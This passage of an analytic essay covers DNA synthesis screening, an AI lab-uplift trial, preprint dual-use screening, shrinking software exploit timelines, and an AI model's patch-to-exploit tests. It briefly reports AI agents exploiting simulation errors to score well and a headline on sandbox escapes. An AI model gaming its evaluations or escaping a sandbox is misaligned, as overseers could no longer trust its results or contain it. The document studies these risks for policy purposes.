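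Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the laboratory, must now normally block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, counts this among the policy's strengths. NTI also welcomes the penalties, because one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

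*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises in Chinese the reactions *Science* collected from three biosecurity specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT agreed that misuse would become harder but found some key terms vague and thought the minimum length still left a gap. Gronvall noted that the rules for machines cover only new ones. Manufacturers may offer to buy back machines already in use, but they don't have to.

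The specialists also doubt that anyone will pay for all this. NIST must do a lot of work in a short time, and its duties depend on money that Congress may not provide. Buyers cannot use approved suppliers until NIST has tested the screening systems those suppliers need, so a staff shortage there could delay both suppliers and buyers. Esvelt also expects university biosafety officers to face a much heavier workload.

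The policy does not cover private buyers. A supplier that serves both covered and private buyers may screen everyone, but one with only private buyers has little reason to bear the cost. Somebody with bad intentions would look for that supplier, so the policy gives much less protection than the share of the market it covers would suggest. Careful companies also lose business to careless ones. Several large American DNA makers therefore want a law that covers the whole market. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined them in an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Two bipartisan bills are before Congress.

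An American law would not bind foreign suppliers that sell only abroad. But Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks many foreign suppliers would adopt screening to keep access to American customers. This would spread a standard faster than a treaty would, but it depends on Congress acting and on the American market staying large. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on their own rules.

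### Does AI help beginners in the laboratory?

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Such tests did not measure whether a beginner could turn the answers into laboratory results. Earlier studies had mostly compared written plans. Chan and colleagues describe two, one by OpenAI with 100 participants and another by the research institute RAND. Neither found that AI gave a significant benefit over using the internet.

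In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the largest public trial of how AI affects novices' hands-on work in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. Their only training covered safety and how to use AI. The companies' safety filters were off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

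| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no detectable difference on the main measure, but only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The result is statistically compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

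The models did seem to help people get started. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and its members succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end, participants with AI found it less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

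The success rate may have been low because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that no adviser can supply in text, or because the advice was bad. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to determine which by reviewing the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for one task, in which people had to choose pieces of DNA and join them.

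In the original analysis, 12 of the 56 people in the AI group who had asked for the right materials completed the task, which suggested a 21% success rate at the bench. Many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces and then used those. According to the notebooks, only 29 people began their last attempt with pieces and a method that could have worked. If those 29 are the fair comparison, the success rate at the bench was 41%.

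The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because people who chose correctly may also have had better manual skills. It is still evidence that much of the failure came from the models' advice rather than the novices' technique. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect.

AI's benefit is clearer in work done entirely on a computer than in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The laboratory results came from different people, models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that AI shortens the design stage of translation more than the production stage.

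### Dual-use findings in open preprints

A model can also draw on biologists' published work. Many biologists post their papers on bioRxiv, a public server, before any journal has reviewed them. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined the titles and abstracts of 52,713 such papers from 2024 and 2025. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,361. GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on 17 signs of dual-use risk and flagged the 232 that averaged at least 3 on at least one sign.

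That is 23% of the papers the model read, not of everything on the server. If the same share held for the rest of the keyword matches, the total would be about 550 papers, or 1% of the original set. A small team could read five or six papers a week, so the problem looks far more manageable here than in cryptography, with its crowded preprint archive.

But the scores are not very reliable. When a second model rated the same 1,000 papers, its average score was about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1's own scores also varied between runs, and only eight of the 17 signs produced scores consistent enough even for exploratory work. Sharma and colleagues did not have experts check the results on a large scale, and they point out that an abstract with worrying words may be of no use to an attacker.

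The study gives stronger evidence of gaps in review than of the level of danger. An author can post a paper online before any journal checks it for dual-use risk. The board that reviewed the two H5N1 papers spent months deciding whether they should be published. Today, both could be online before the board met. AI screening could give reviewers a few minutes' warning of such a paper, but only if the model were more reliable and someone were ready to act on the result.

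### The barriers that remain

Experts disagree about how much protection tacit knowledge still gives. Chan and colleagues consider it a substantial barrier, and the low completion rate in the Active Site trial supports their view. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together very different skills and that an attacker might need only basic ones. They warn biosecurity officials against relying on attackers' inexperience for security.

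Both can be right. A lack of skill stopped, or helped to stop, most of the participants in 2025. But nobody put this barrier in place, and nobody can strengthen it if AI weakens it. It also protects mainly against people working alone. An organised group can recruit someone who already has the skill, and an insider at a laboratory has the skill, the equipment and permission to be there.

Automation may also make laboratory skill less of a barrier. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by an AI model. Few people have such robots, and their owners can decide who uses them. If robots do replace skilled workers, access to well-equipped automated laboratories will need checks like those now being introduced for made-to-order DNA.

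Governments can do more about materials than about any other barrier. A supplier can refuse a suspicious order no matter how good the buyer's AI adviser is, and without knowing which discovery prompted it. But most screening systems have looked for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI tools are producing new ones, so NIST will have to update its list and tests continually.

The need for laboratory testing gives the most protection when a pathogen's design is new. AI has helped scientists to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which worked in the laboratory, but as of September 2026 no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked. A pathogen designed on a computer may fail to grow, spread or cause disease, and finding out requires a long series of difficult and dangerous experiments. A state programme could carry these out, but most individuals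 could not. The need for testing gives much less protection against pathogens that already exist in nature, and screening for known sequences is most useful against these.

All of these barriers have gaps, so several specialists also want more money for defence. Gronvall calls screening one tool among many and would spend more on vaccines and hospitals. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), also covers detection, attribution and response alongside prevention. Such measures help in natural epidemics too, which makes them easier to justify if no attack comes.

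The risk of an attack that starts with an order for DNA depends heavily on whether screening improves before the advice AI models give. The president ordered new screening rules in May 2025, a month before the Active Site participants began work with models that often misled them. By November 2026 newer models had stopped making several of those mistakes, but the screening rules will not be fully in force until October 2027.

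## Software flaws, 2000 to 2026: exploitation overtakes repair

A software attack needs no made-to-order DNA or laboratory, so suppliers have nothing to withhold and the main safeguard is repair. Since about 2000, people who find flaws in software have usually told the maker privately and allowed time for a fix before publishing. This protects users as long as attackers take longer to find and use a flaw than defenders take to remove it. By 2025, according to the security company Mandiant, attackers were on average using flaws a week before a fix came out. Most of this speedup happened before AI could have contributed much, but in 2026 AI models became able to turn some fixes into attacks within hours.

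### How disclosure came to have deadlines

A flaw usually begins as a mistake in the code and can go unnoticed for years. Someone who finds it and wants it repaired reports it to the software's maker, who writes a patch, an update that removes the flaw. Users are safe only once they have installed the patch. Until then, an attacker who knows of the flaw can exploit it, meaning use it to break in. Specialists call the flaw a zero-day if the first attack comes before a patch exists, because the maker has had no days to repair it, and an n-day if the first attack comes after the patch.

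In the 1990s, someone who found a software flaw could report it privately to the maker, who could ignore it indefinitely, or post it on a public mailing list, which forced the maker to act but also told attackers about the flaw. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes only after a set time for repair. In October 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for flaw reports at Carnegie Mellon University, announced that it would normally publish 45 days after a report, whether or not a patch was ready. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, and gave makers 90 days. It later began waiting another 30 days after a timely patch so that users could install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry's convention as 90 days from discovery, or around 45 days from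 the patch if the maker finishes early.

The disclosure deadline pushes the maker to fix the flaw, and keeping the flaw secret until then protects users. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?*, an analysis of 473 exploited flaws, supports this secrecy. When somebody published attack code before the patch was released, attackers gained an average of 47 days, and companies took longer to repair their systems even after the patch came out. This is only a correlation, and flaws that become public early may also be harder to fix.

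### What the deadlines assume

Suppose that the maker needs *r* days to write a patch and users need another *i* days to install it. An attacker who finds the flaw independently is ready to use it after *f* days, and one who waits for the patch needs *x* days to work out an attack from it. Users escape harm only if

*r* < *f* and *i* < *x*

If the maker needs 60 days to write a patch and users need another 30 to install it, someone else who finds the flaw after 200 days is too late to exploit it, and so is an attacker who needs 45 days to build an attack from the patch. If building that attack takes only one day, users are exposed for 29 days, and a faster maker cannot shorten that period. If someone else finds the flaw independently and has an attack ready after 40 days, the attack comes 20 days before the patch, however quickly users install updates.

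A patch shows an attacker which part of the software changed, so keeping the flaw's details secret afterwards gives only partial protection. Defenders relied on the scarcity of the expertise needed to work backwards from a patch. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives two well-known examples of the delay. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and in 2023 a public exploit for Citrix Bleed took about two weeks.

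### From 63 days to minus seven

Time-to-exploit is the number of days between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, measures it from the patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the mean for 2025 at minus seven days, which means that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch. The older figures are in two Help Net Security articles, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* and *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and in prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*.

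| Period | Mean time-to-exploit, in days | Exploited flaws first used before a patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 | 58% (2018–2019) |
| To early 2021 | 44 | – |
| 2021–2022 | 32 | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 | – |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) | – |

For each exploited flaw, analysts subtract the date of the patch from the date of the first known attack, then average the results. An attack before the patch counts as a negative number. In an invented set of ten flaws, attackers first use six of them 20 days before the patch and the other four 25 days after it, so the mean is −2 days. If attackers had used one of those four 20 days before the patch instead, the mean would fall to −6.5 days, even though nobody had become faster at developing attacks from patches.

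Attacks on software flaws tend to begin earlier than the records suggest. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), Mandiant's analysis of 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019, notes that victims often do not publish the date of the first attack and that some attacks go unnoticed.

The mean also depends heavily on a few very late cases. That 60-flaw sample included two flaws, numbered in 2010 and 2012, that attackers were first seen using in 2019. A single nine-year delay adds about 55 days to an average over 60 flaws. Mandiant's 2023 sample covered only flaws disclosed that year, so it could not include such a long delay. In *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, Google community manager matthewnichols (2024) counts 138 flaws in that sample, 97 first used before a patch and 41 after. According to prog.world, the analysts reached the five-day figure only after some correction to the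 data. If the 63-day average came from the earlier sample, as seems likely, part of the fall comes from the change in which flaws Mandiant counted.

Attackers who waited for the patch do not seem to have become much faster over those years. In the older sample, attackers first used about 25 flaws after a patch, about 28% of them within a week and 64% within a month. (Xiao and colleagues write that 16 of the 25 took a month or more, but by Mandiant's percentages about 16 took less.) The security company StackHawk (2026) quotes Google's later figures as 29% and 56%. The samples are small, but they suggest that the mean fell mostly because more attackers struck before the patch and the very late cases dropped out.

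### Why other figures differ

Most other trackers count from the day a flaw appears in the public list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), not from the patch. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), from the company VulnCheck, counts this way and reports a median, which a few extreme cases cannot change much. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) uses the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA adds a flaw when it confirms an attack, which can be long after the attack itself. It opened the catalogue only in November 2021 and added many old flaws at once, so their delays look longer than they were. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* uses the same catalogue but appears to concentrate on serious, newly disclosed flaws.

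CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) is based on attacks that the company's software detected on working servers, so the data can include an attack before any victim reports it. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *From 745 days to 44* gives figures from Flashpoint, another security company.

| Data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant (Kutscher) | Mean, from patch to first known attack | −7 days in 2025 |
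| VulnCheck (Garrity) | Median, from publication to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |
| CISA catalogue (Heaton) | Median, from publication to listing | 272 days |
| CISA catalogue (Rapid7) | Median and mean time to listing | Median from 8.5 days to 5, mean from 61 to 28.5 |
| CrowdSec | Share attacked within a day of publication | 36% of 332 exploited flaws |
| Flashpoint (Black Hat Middle East and Africa) | Mean, from disclosure to first observed attack | 745 days in 2020, 44 in 2025 |

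Nearly half the flaws in Heaton's data entered the catalogue more than a year after publication, and one in eight entered it on or before the day of publication. Organisations therefore have to deal with both very fast and very slow attacks, which no single average can describe.

As in the studies of industrial innovation, the slow cases for recent years are still missing, which may explain part of Flashpoint's steep fall. Leaving out slow cases can turn an ordinary mean from positive to negative, although StackHawk, which accepts that this bias exists, argues that it can only pull a figure toward zero. In the invented example, adding an eleventh flaw that attackers first use two years after its patch raises the mean from −6.5 days to about 60.

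### How much of the fall AI caused

Mandiant's mean time to exploit had already dropped to five days in 2023, when AI models could do little of the skilled work of building an attack. Zero-days had become common even earlier. Google Cloud puts the earlier norm at 10 to 15 a year, and *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) counts 106 in 2021 and 97 in 2023. Attacks also spread from seven makers' products in 2018 to 31 makers' products in 2023, which Google Cloud attributes to the money that intrusions bring in. Better detection may account for some of the increase. Google counted 90 zero-days in 2025, within the range of the previous few years.

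Kutscher does not consider the breaches of 2025 the direct result of AI. Attackers used it to write more convincing messages and to help malicious programs avoid detection, but most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. Verizon, the telecoms company, made a much stronger claim when it announced its own 2026 report. IT Brew's *By the numbers* quotes it as saying that AI was shrinking the window for defence "from months to mere hours". But Verizon's data stop at the end of October 2025, as CPO Magazine notes, so they cannot show the effect of the models released in 2026.

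The figures for 2026 are mixed. Garrity's median fell by a third, which is consistent with AI making attackers faster. Yet the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Attackers used about 200 of the flaws published in that half-year within 31 days, about the same number as in Garrity's earlier figures, although the number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Rapid7's data for the third quarter, but a single quarter cannot show a trend.

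Garrity also traced 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI and found confirmed attacks on only 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. This is good evidence that AI-found flaws are not especially dangerous once a defender has reported them. It provides little evidence about attackers' use of AI, because criminals do not publicly claim credit for the flaws they find with it. The amount of attack code posted online is not a useful guide either. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that AI has increased the number of postings, but that many are fakes or contain no attack code.

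### Patches that wait to be installed

Organisations were taking longer to repair flaws even as attackers exploited them sooner. CyberScoop quotes Verizon's finding that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. The more than 13,000 organisations in the study had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue that affected them, down from 38%. The typical organisation had 16 such flaws, compared with 11 a year earlier, so a heavier workload probably explains much of the decline.

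Some of the delay is justified. An update can break a system that a business depends on, so administrators test it first. A factory or hospital may be able to stop its machines only at fixed times, and the owner of a medical device may have to wait for its manufacturer. Vendors also stop supporting older products, and Lidestri and Rowe found in *Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities* that patching slows markedly five years after a product's release.

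Installing a patch quickly is still worthwhile when the first attack comes before the patch, because other attackers often follow. Help Net Security reports that in 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software as a zero-day, and three more began after Microsoft had released patches in late July. Prompt installation could have protected the later victims.

### What AI models could do by mid-2026

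On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at attacking software to release to everyone. About 50 organisations received access and within weeks found more than ten thousand flaws they rated as serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

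Anthropic also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be as serious as the model had rated them.

Xiao and colleagues then tested how well models could turn a patch into an attack. They gave Mythos Preview the kind of information an attacker would have once the fix was public, for 18 flaws in Firefox and 21 in the core of Microsoft Windows. The model first had to crash the software by triggering the flaw, to show that it had located the mistake, and then produce a working attack.

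| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws the model could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Time to trigger the first | about 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working attacks | 8 | 8 |
| Cost of the working attacks | – | $15,700, or about $2,000 each |

The first working attack on Firefox took just under an hour, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. Mozilla's fixes appear in its public code before they reach users, and the median gap for these flaws was 19 days. The first attack was therefore ready 18 days before the repaired browser. Microsoft's automatic service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a customer's devices and does not force a restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues estimate that the model would have finished all eight Windows attacks before any device in such a fleet had received the update.

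Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but the model could trigger 13 of those. Administrators who use such ratings to decide what to patch first may be putting off the wrong repairs.

These results come from the company that makes the model, and they leave out parts of a real attack. The Firefox tests used only the component that runs web pages' code, without the browser's other defences, and the Windows flaws help only an attacker who already has some access to the machine. An attacker must also choose targets, reach them and avoid detection. Still, the step that used to require the scarcest skill now costs a few thousand dollars. Less capable models managed little of the last step. Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, produced two working attacks on Firefox and none on Windows, even with its safeguards switched off.

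### Giving defenders the model first

The restricted release, called Project Glasswing, is an example of staged access, in which vetted users receive a capability before everyone else. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the model's skill at building complete attacks was one of the main reasons for restricting the release. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more members on 2 June, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months.

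A week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Anthropic says the model passes questions on some dangerous topics to a weaker one. Mythos 5, the version without those restrictions, went only to vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A US export-control directive then suspended access to both. By November, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2, which Kovacs (2026) describes as even better at finding flaws in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

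Defenders thus had nine weeks before the public release, less than the 90 days a software maker normally gets to fix a single flaw. How much this head start helped depends on how long the public version's safeguards hold and how soon a rival releases a similar model without them.

Maintainers of open-source software could not make full use of the time. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to them, and they had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

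VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) follows the project to 2 November. Anthropic's public ledger then listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed. Since early September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck calls this "a staggering failure". It also objects that a newer Anthropic service leaves maintainers to check its reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had nine still to assess.

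That verdict is too harsh, because the ledger covers only open-source projects. It leaves out repairs that Glasswing's members made to their own products, and Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed its total. It also misses some open-source fixes, since VulnCheck itself found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. But the backlog is growing, as one would expect if a model speeds up finding flaws much more than repairing them. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws. Either defenders reached the rest first or attackers already had enough other flaws to use, and the figures are not enough to tell which.

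### Faster repair

AI can write patches as well as find flaws. Anthropic reports that companies using its Claude Security tool repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, compared with the 75 serious ones that open-source maintainers had patched by the same date. The companies were fixing their own code, so they did not need to persuade a volunteer to accept each change, and the 2,100 probably included many minor flaws. The difference therefore reflects how the work was organised more than the software itself. Users also still have to install patches that AI writes.

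Officials have shortened their deadlines too. In 2021 CISA generally gave US civilian agencies two weeks to repair recent flaws that attackers were already using. According to Garrity, its directive BOD 26-04 sets a limit as short as three days for flaws with the most dangerous combinations of known attacks, easy automation, serious effects and exposure to the internet. Three days is a fourteenth of Verizon's median but still much longer than Mythos Preview needed for its first Firefox attack, and the limit cannot prevent attacks that come before the patch. Mozilla has moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly.

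Xiao and colleagues think reducing the number of flaws would be a more lasting solution. Programmers can rewrite important components in languages that rule out common memory errors, and makers can add protections that block a whole class of attacks at once. Both measures work even when no one has found the particular flaw. But rewriting old software takes years, and some devices will never receive the new version.

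### Do 90 days still make sense?

One argument for a shorter period is that a flaw is now less likely to stay secret, since other people can run similar models over the same code. The ledger marks about 1,650 of Anthropic's findings as duplicates, and VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while reports wait. Some of the duplicates may be Anthropic's own repeated findings, so the count is weak evidence of how quickly an attacker would find the same flaw.

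Maintainers have the opposite complaint. A team that could meet a 90-day limit when it received a few serious reports a year may not manage with dozens at once, and publishing on schedule would then expose its users. In July, Garrity counted more than 150 Anthropic findings that were past the company's own deadline and still unpublished.

The two sides are partly talking about different delays. Before a patch exists, the right period depends on how fast the maker can work and whether attackers already know of the flaw. Google has long used a limit of seven days where attacks are under way. After the patch, waiting another 30 or 45 days to publish details protects users much less than it used to, because a model can often build an attack without them, as the Firefox and Windows tests show. Defenders could use the details to recognise attacks. In 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it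 names the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, but does not describe the flaw. This gives companies that build on the product time to prepare for the patch.

A 90-day limit remains useful for making a reluctant company act. As an estimate of how long defenders have, it is out of date.

### Why software went first

An attack on software is software, so nobody has to manufacture anything. Once one copy works, an attacker can send it to thousands of machines at almost no cost. Testing is also easy, because a failed attempt harms nobody and the attacker can try again within seconds. Such testing suits AI models particularly well, because they can check immediately whether an attempt succeeded.

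Defenders benefit from the same conditions until the patch is ready. They can also copy the patch instantly, but they must then install it on every machine without breaking anything, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

| Field | No physical production | Instant copying | Cheap, quick testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code-breaking | Yes, unless the attack needs a quantum computer | Yes | Sometimes, though experts may need weeks to check a result |
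| Pathogens | No | Designs only, although a living agent can multiply | No |
| Chemical weapons | No | Designs only | No |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Designs only | No |

The factoring records of September 2026 suggest that code-breaking is the field most similar to software. The biggest difference is that defenders need years to replace an encryption standard, while a software patch can take two weeks.

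## Will AI shorten the gap in other fields?

An AI model can take an attacker most of the way from a software flaw to a working attack, because the attack requires no manufacturing. Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons take physical work, and experts disagree about how much AI will speed that up. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to bring a century of technological progress within a decade. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades. Both forecasts could come true, because they mostly concern different steps between discovery and use. That combination would be bad for safety if an attacker could skip the slow steps.

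### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human effort worldwide grows about 4% a year. They measure AI effort by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would multiply AI research effort by 25 every year.

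Growth in AI research effort matters little while AI can do only a small part of research. It would matter a great deal once AI contributed as much as all human researchers together, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely within two decades and quite possible within one. With human effort growing 4% a year and AI effort growing 25-fold, the combined total would then grow about thirteenfold in a year.

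Progress would rise by less than research effort, because scientists tend to make the easiest discoveries first and people who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. In their conservative projection, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. The projection assumes that companies can no longer increase the computing power they use to train a model, and that AI does not speed up its own improvement.

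Research also needs experiments and equipment, and some experiments cannot start until others have finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this but think it will not prevent the acceleration. A century's worth of progress is a total across all fields, so fast progress in mathematics and computing could make up for slow progress in medicine. AI could also plan each experiment with great care, reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and eventually run others with robots. To be cautious, they raise their estimate of the required growth in effort from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten-million-fold.

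The allowance for experiments is the weakest step. If cells take a week to grow, ten times as much thought won't make them grow in a day. More thought may reduce the number of experiments needed, but the reduction will differ from field to field, which a single multiplier doesn't show.

Their point about decisions is stronger. They compare the accelerated decade to a century of ordinary technical change in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also imagine the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at ten times the speed, so that it lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the government had had to decide within a day, its course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks". AI advisers might help, but leaders would still have to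 read the advice and argue about it, and many institutions work to fixed schedules. In the timing condition, *g* would shrink tenfold while *d* and *p* hardly changed.

### Fission in 240 days

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same compression to the atomic bomb. In their scenario, physicists discover fission in mid-1926 and the first test comes "around 200 days" later, in early 1927. The real interval was about six and a half years, a tenth of which is closer to 240 days.

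The table divides the time to each scientific and engineering step by ten and leaves political events and agreements at their actual speed. It counts days from 17 December 1938.

| Event | Actual day | Day with science ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Paris publishes the number of neutrons per fission | 126 | 13 |
| Szilard writes to Joliot about secrecy | 47 | 47 |
| Physicists work out plutonium and the size of a bomb | about 500 | about 50 |
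| Paris refuses to delay publication | 111 | 111 |
| First test of a bomb | 2,403 | 240 |
| War begins in Europe | 258 | 258 |
| Reference Committee starts work | about 540 | about 540 |
| Press censorship of atomic topics | about 1,640 | about 1,640 |
| Atomic Energy Act takes effect | about 2,940 | about 2,940 |

By day 240 the only safeguard would have been Szilard's patent, which did not bind anyone in Berlin. His letter would have reached Paris as physicists were working out how to make a bomb. The test would have come 18 days before the war that persuaded American physicists to accept censorship. Breit set up his committee in about two months, so willing physicists could have had one before the test, but probably not by day 50, when they would have needed it.

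But this puts the bomb too early. The United States did not make the political decision to start a full-scale project until December 1941, 36 months after the discovery. If that decision had taken just as long, and only the 43 months of work that followed had gone ten times faster, the test would have come about 40 months after the discovery. The Reference Committee would have been in place for nearly two years by then, though it would still have been set up too late to keep plutonium secret. The real figure would be between eight and 40 months, because some of those 36 months went on research that helped to convince officials, and that research could also have gone faster.

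Slow decisions therefore delay both a government's weapon and the response to it. They do not delay an individual or small group in the same way, but no small group could have built the plants the Manhattan Project needed.

### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as important and compare it to electricity. Electricity transformed industry, but only after factory owners had spent decades rebuilding plants designed around a single steam engine.

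In a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan divides the path from discovery to use into four stages: a new method, a product built on it, early use, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. Something limits the speed of each stage. A language model can do well on a test and still be too unreliable to sell as a product. Users have to learn what it is good for, and companies then have to reorganise their work around it. Narayanan also thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, so its progress depends on its use. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

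Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe similar limits in science in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). They expect the cost of a new hypothesis to fall almost to zero while the cost of testing it stays high. Computers can now predict millions of new crystal structures, for example, but somebody has to make and examine each material. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years despite better computational design. A promising molecule from an AI model may still need a decade of clinical trials.

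More ideas could even slow some trials, because treatments designed for ever smaller groups of patients would leave fewer eligible volunteers for each trial. Simulations can rule out bad ideas cheaply, but most are crude, and AI agents are particularly good at finding errors in a simulation that let them score well without solving the real problem.

Economic figures fit the view that adoption is slow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts their forecast for jobs but worries much more than they do about AI's risks. Thompson noted that economic growth had been average so far, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

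These figures are good evidence about the economy but poor evidence about misuse, because an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan grant this, and their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is software that searches for flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed people for years, anyone can download them, and defenders routinely use them in testing. The two admit that the internet's early years were rougher, and that for a time fifteen-year-olds could knock major websites offline. For biology, they rely on the remaining physical steps, such as getting materials, using specialised equipment and applying tacit knowledge. They therefore make two separate arguments, that AI's benefits will spread slowly and that society can cope with its misuse,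 and evidence of slow adoption supports only the first.

### When only part of a process speeds up

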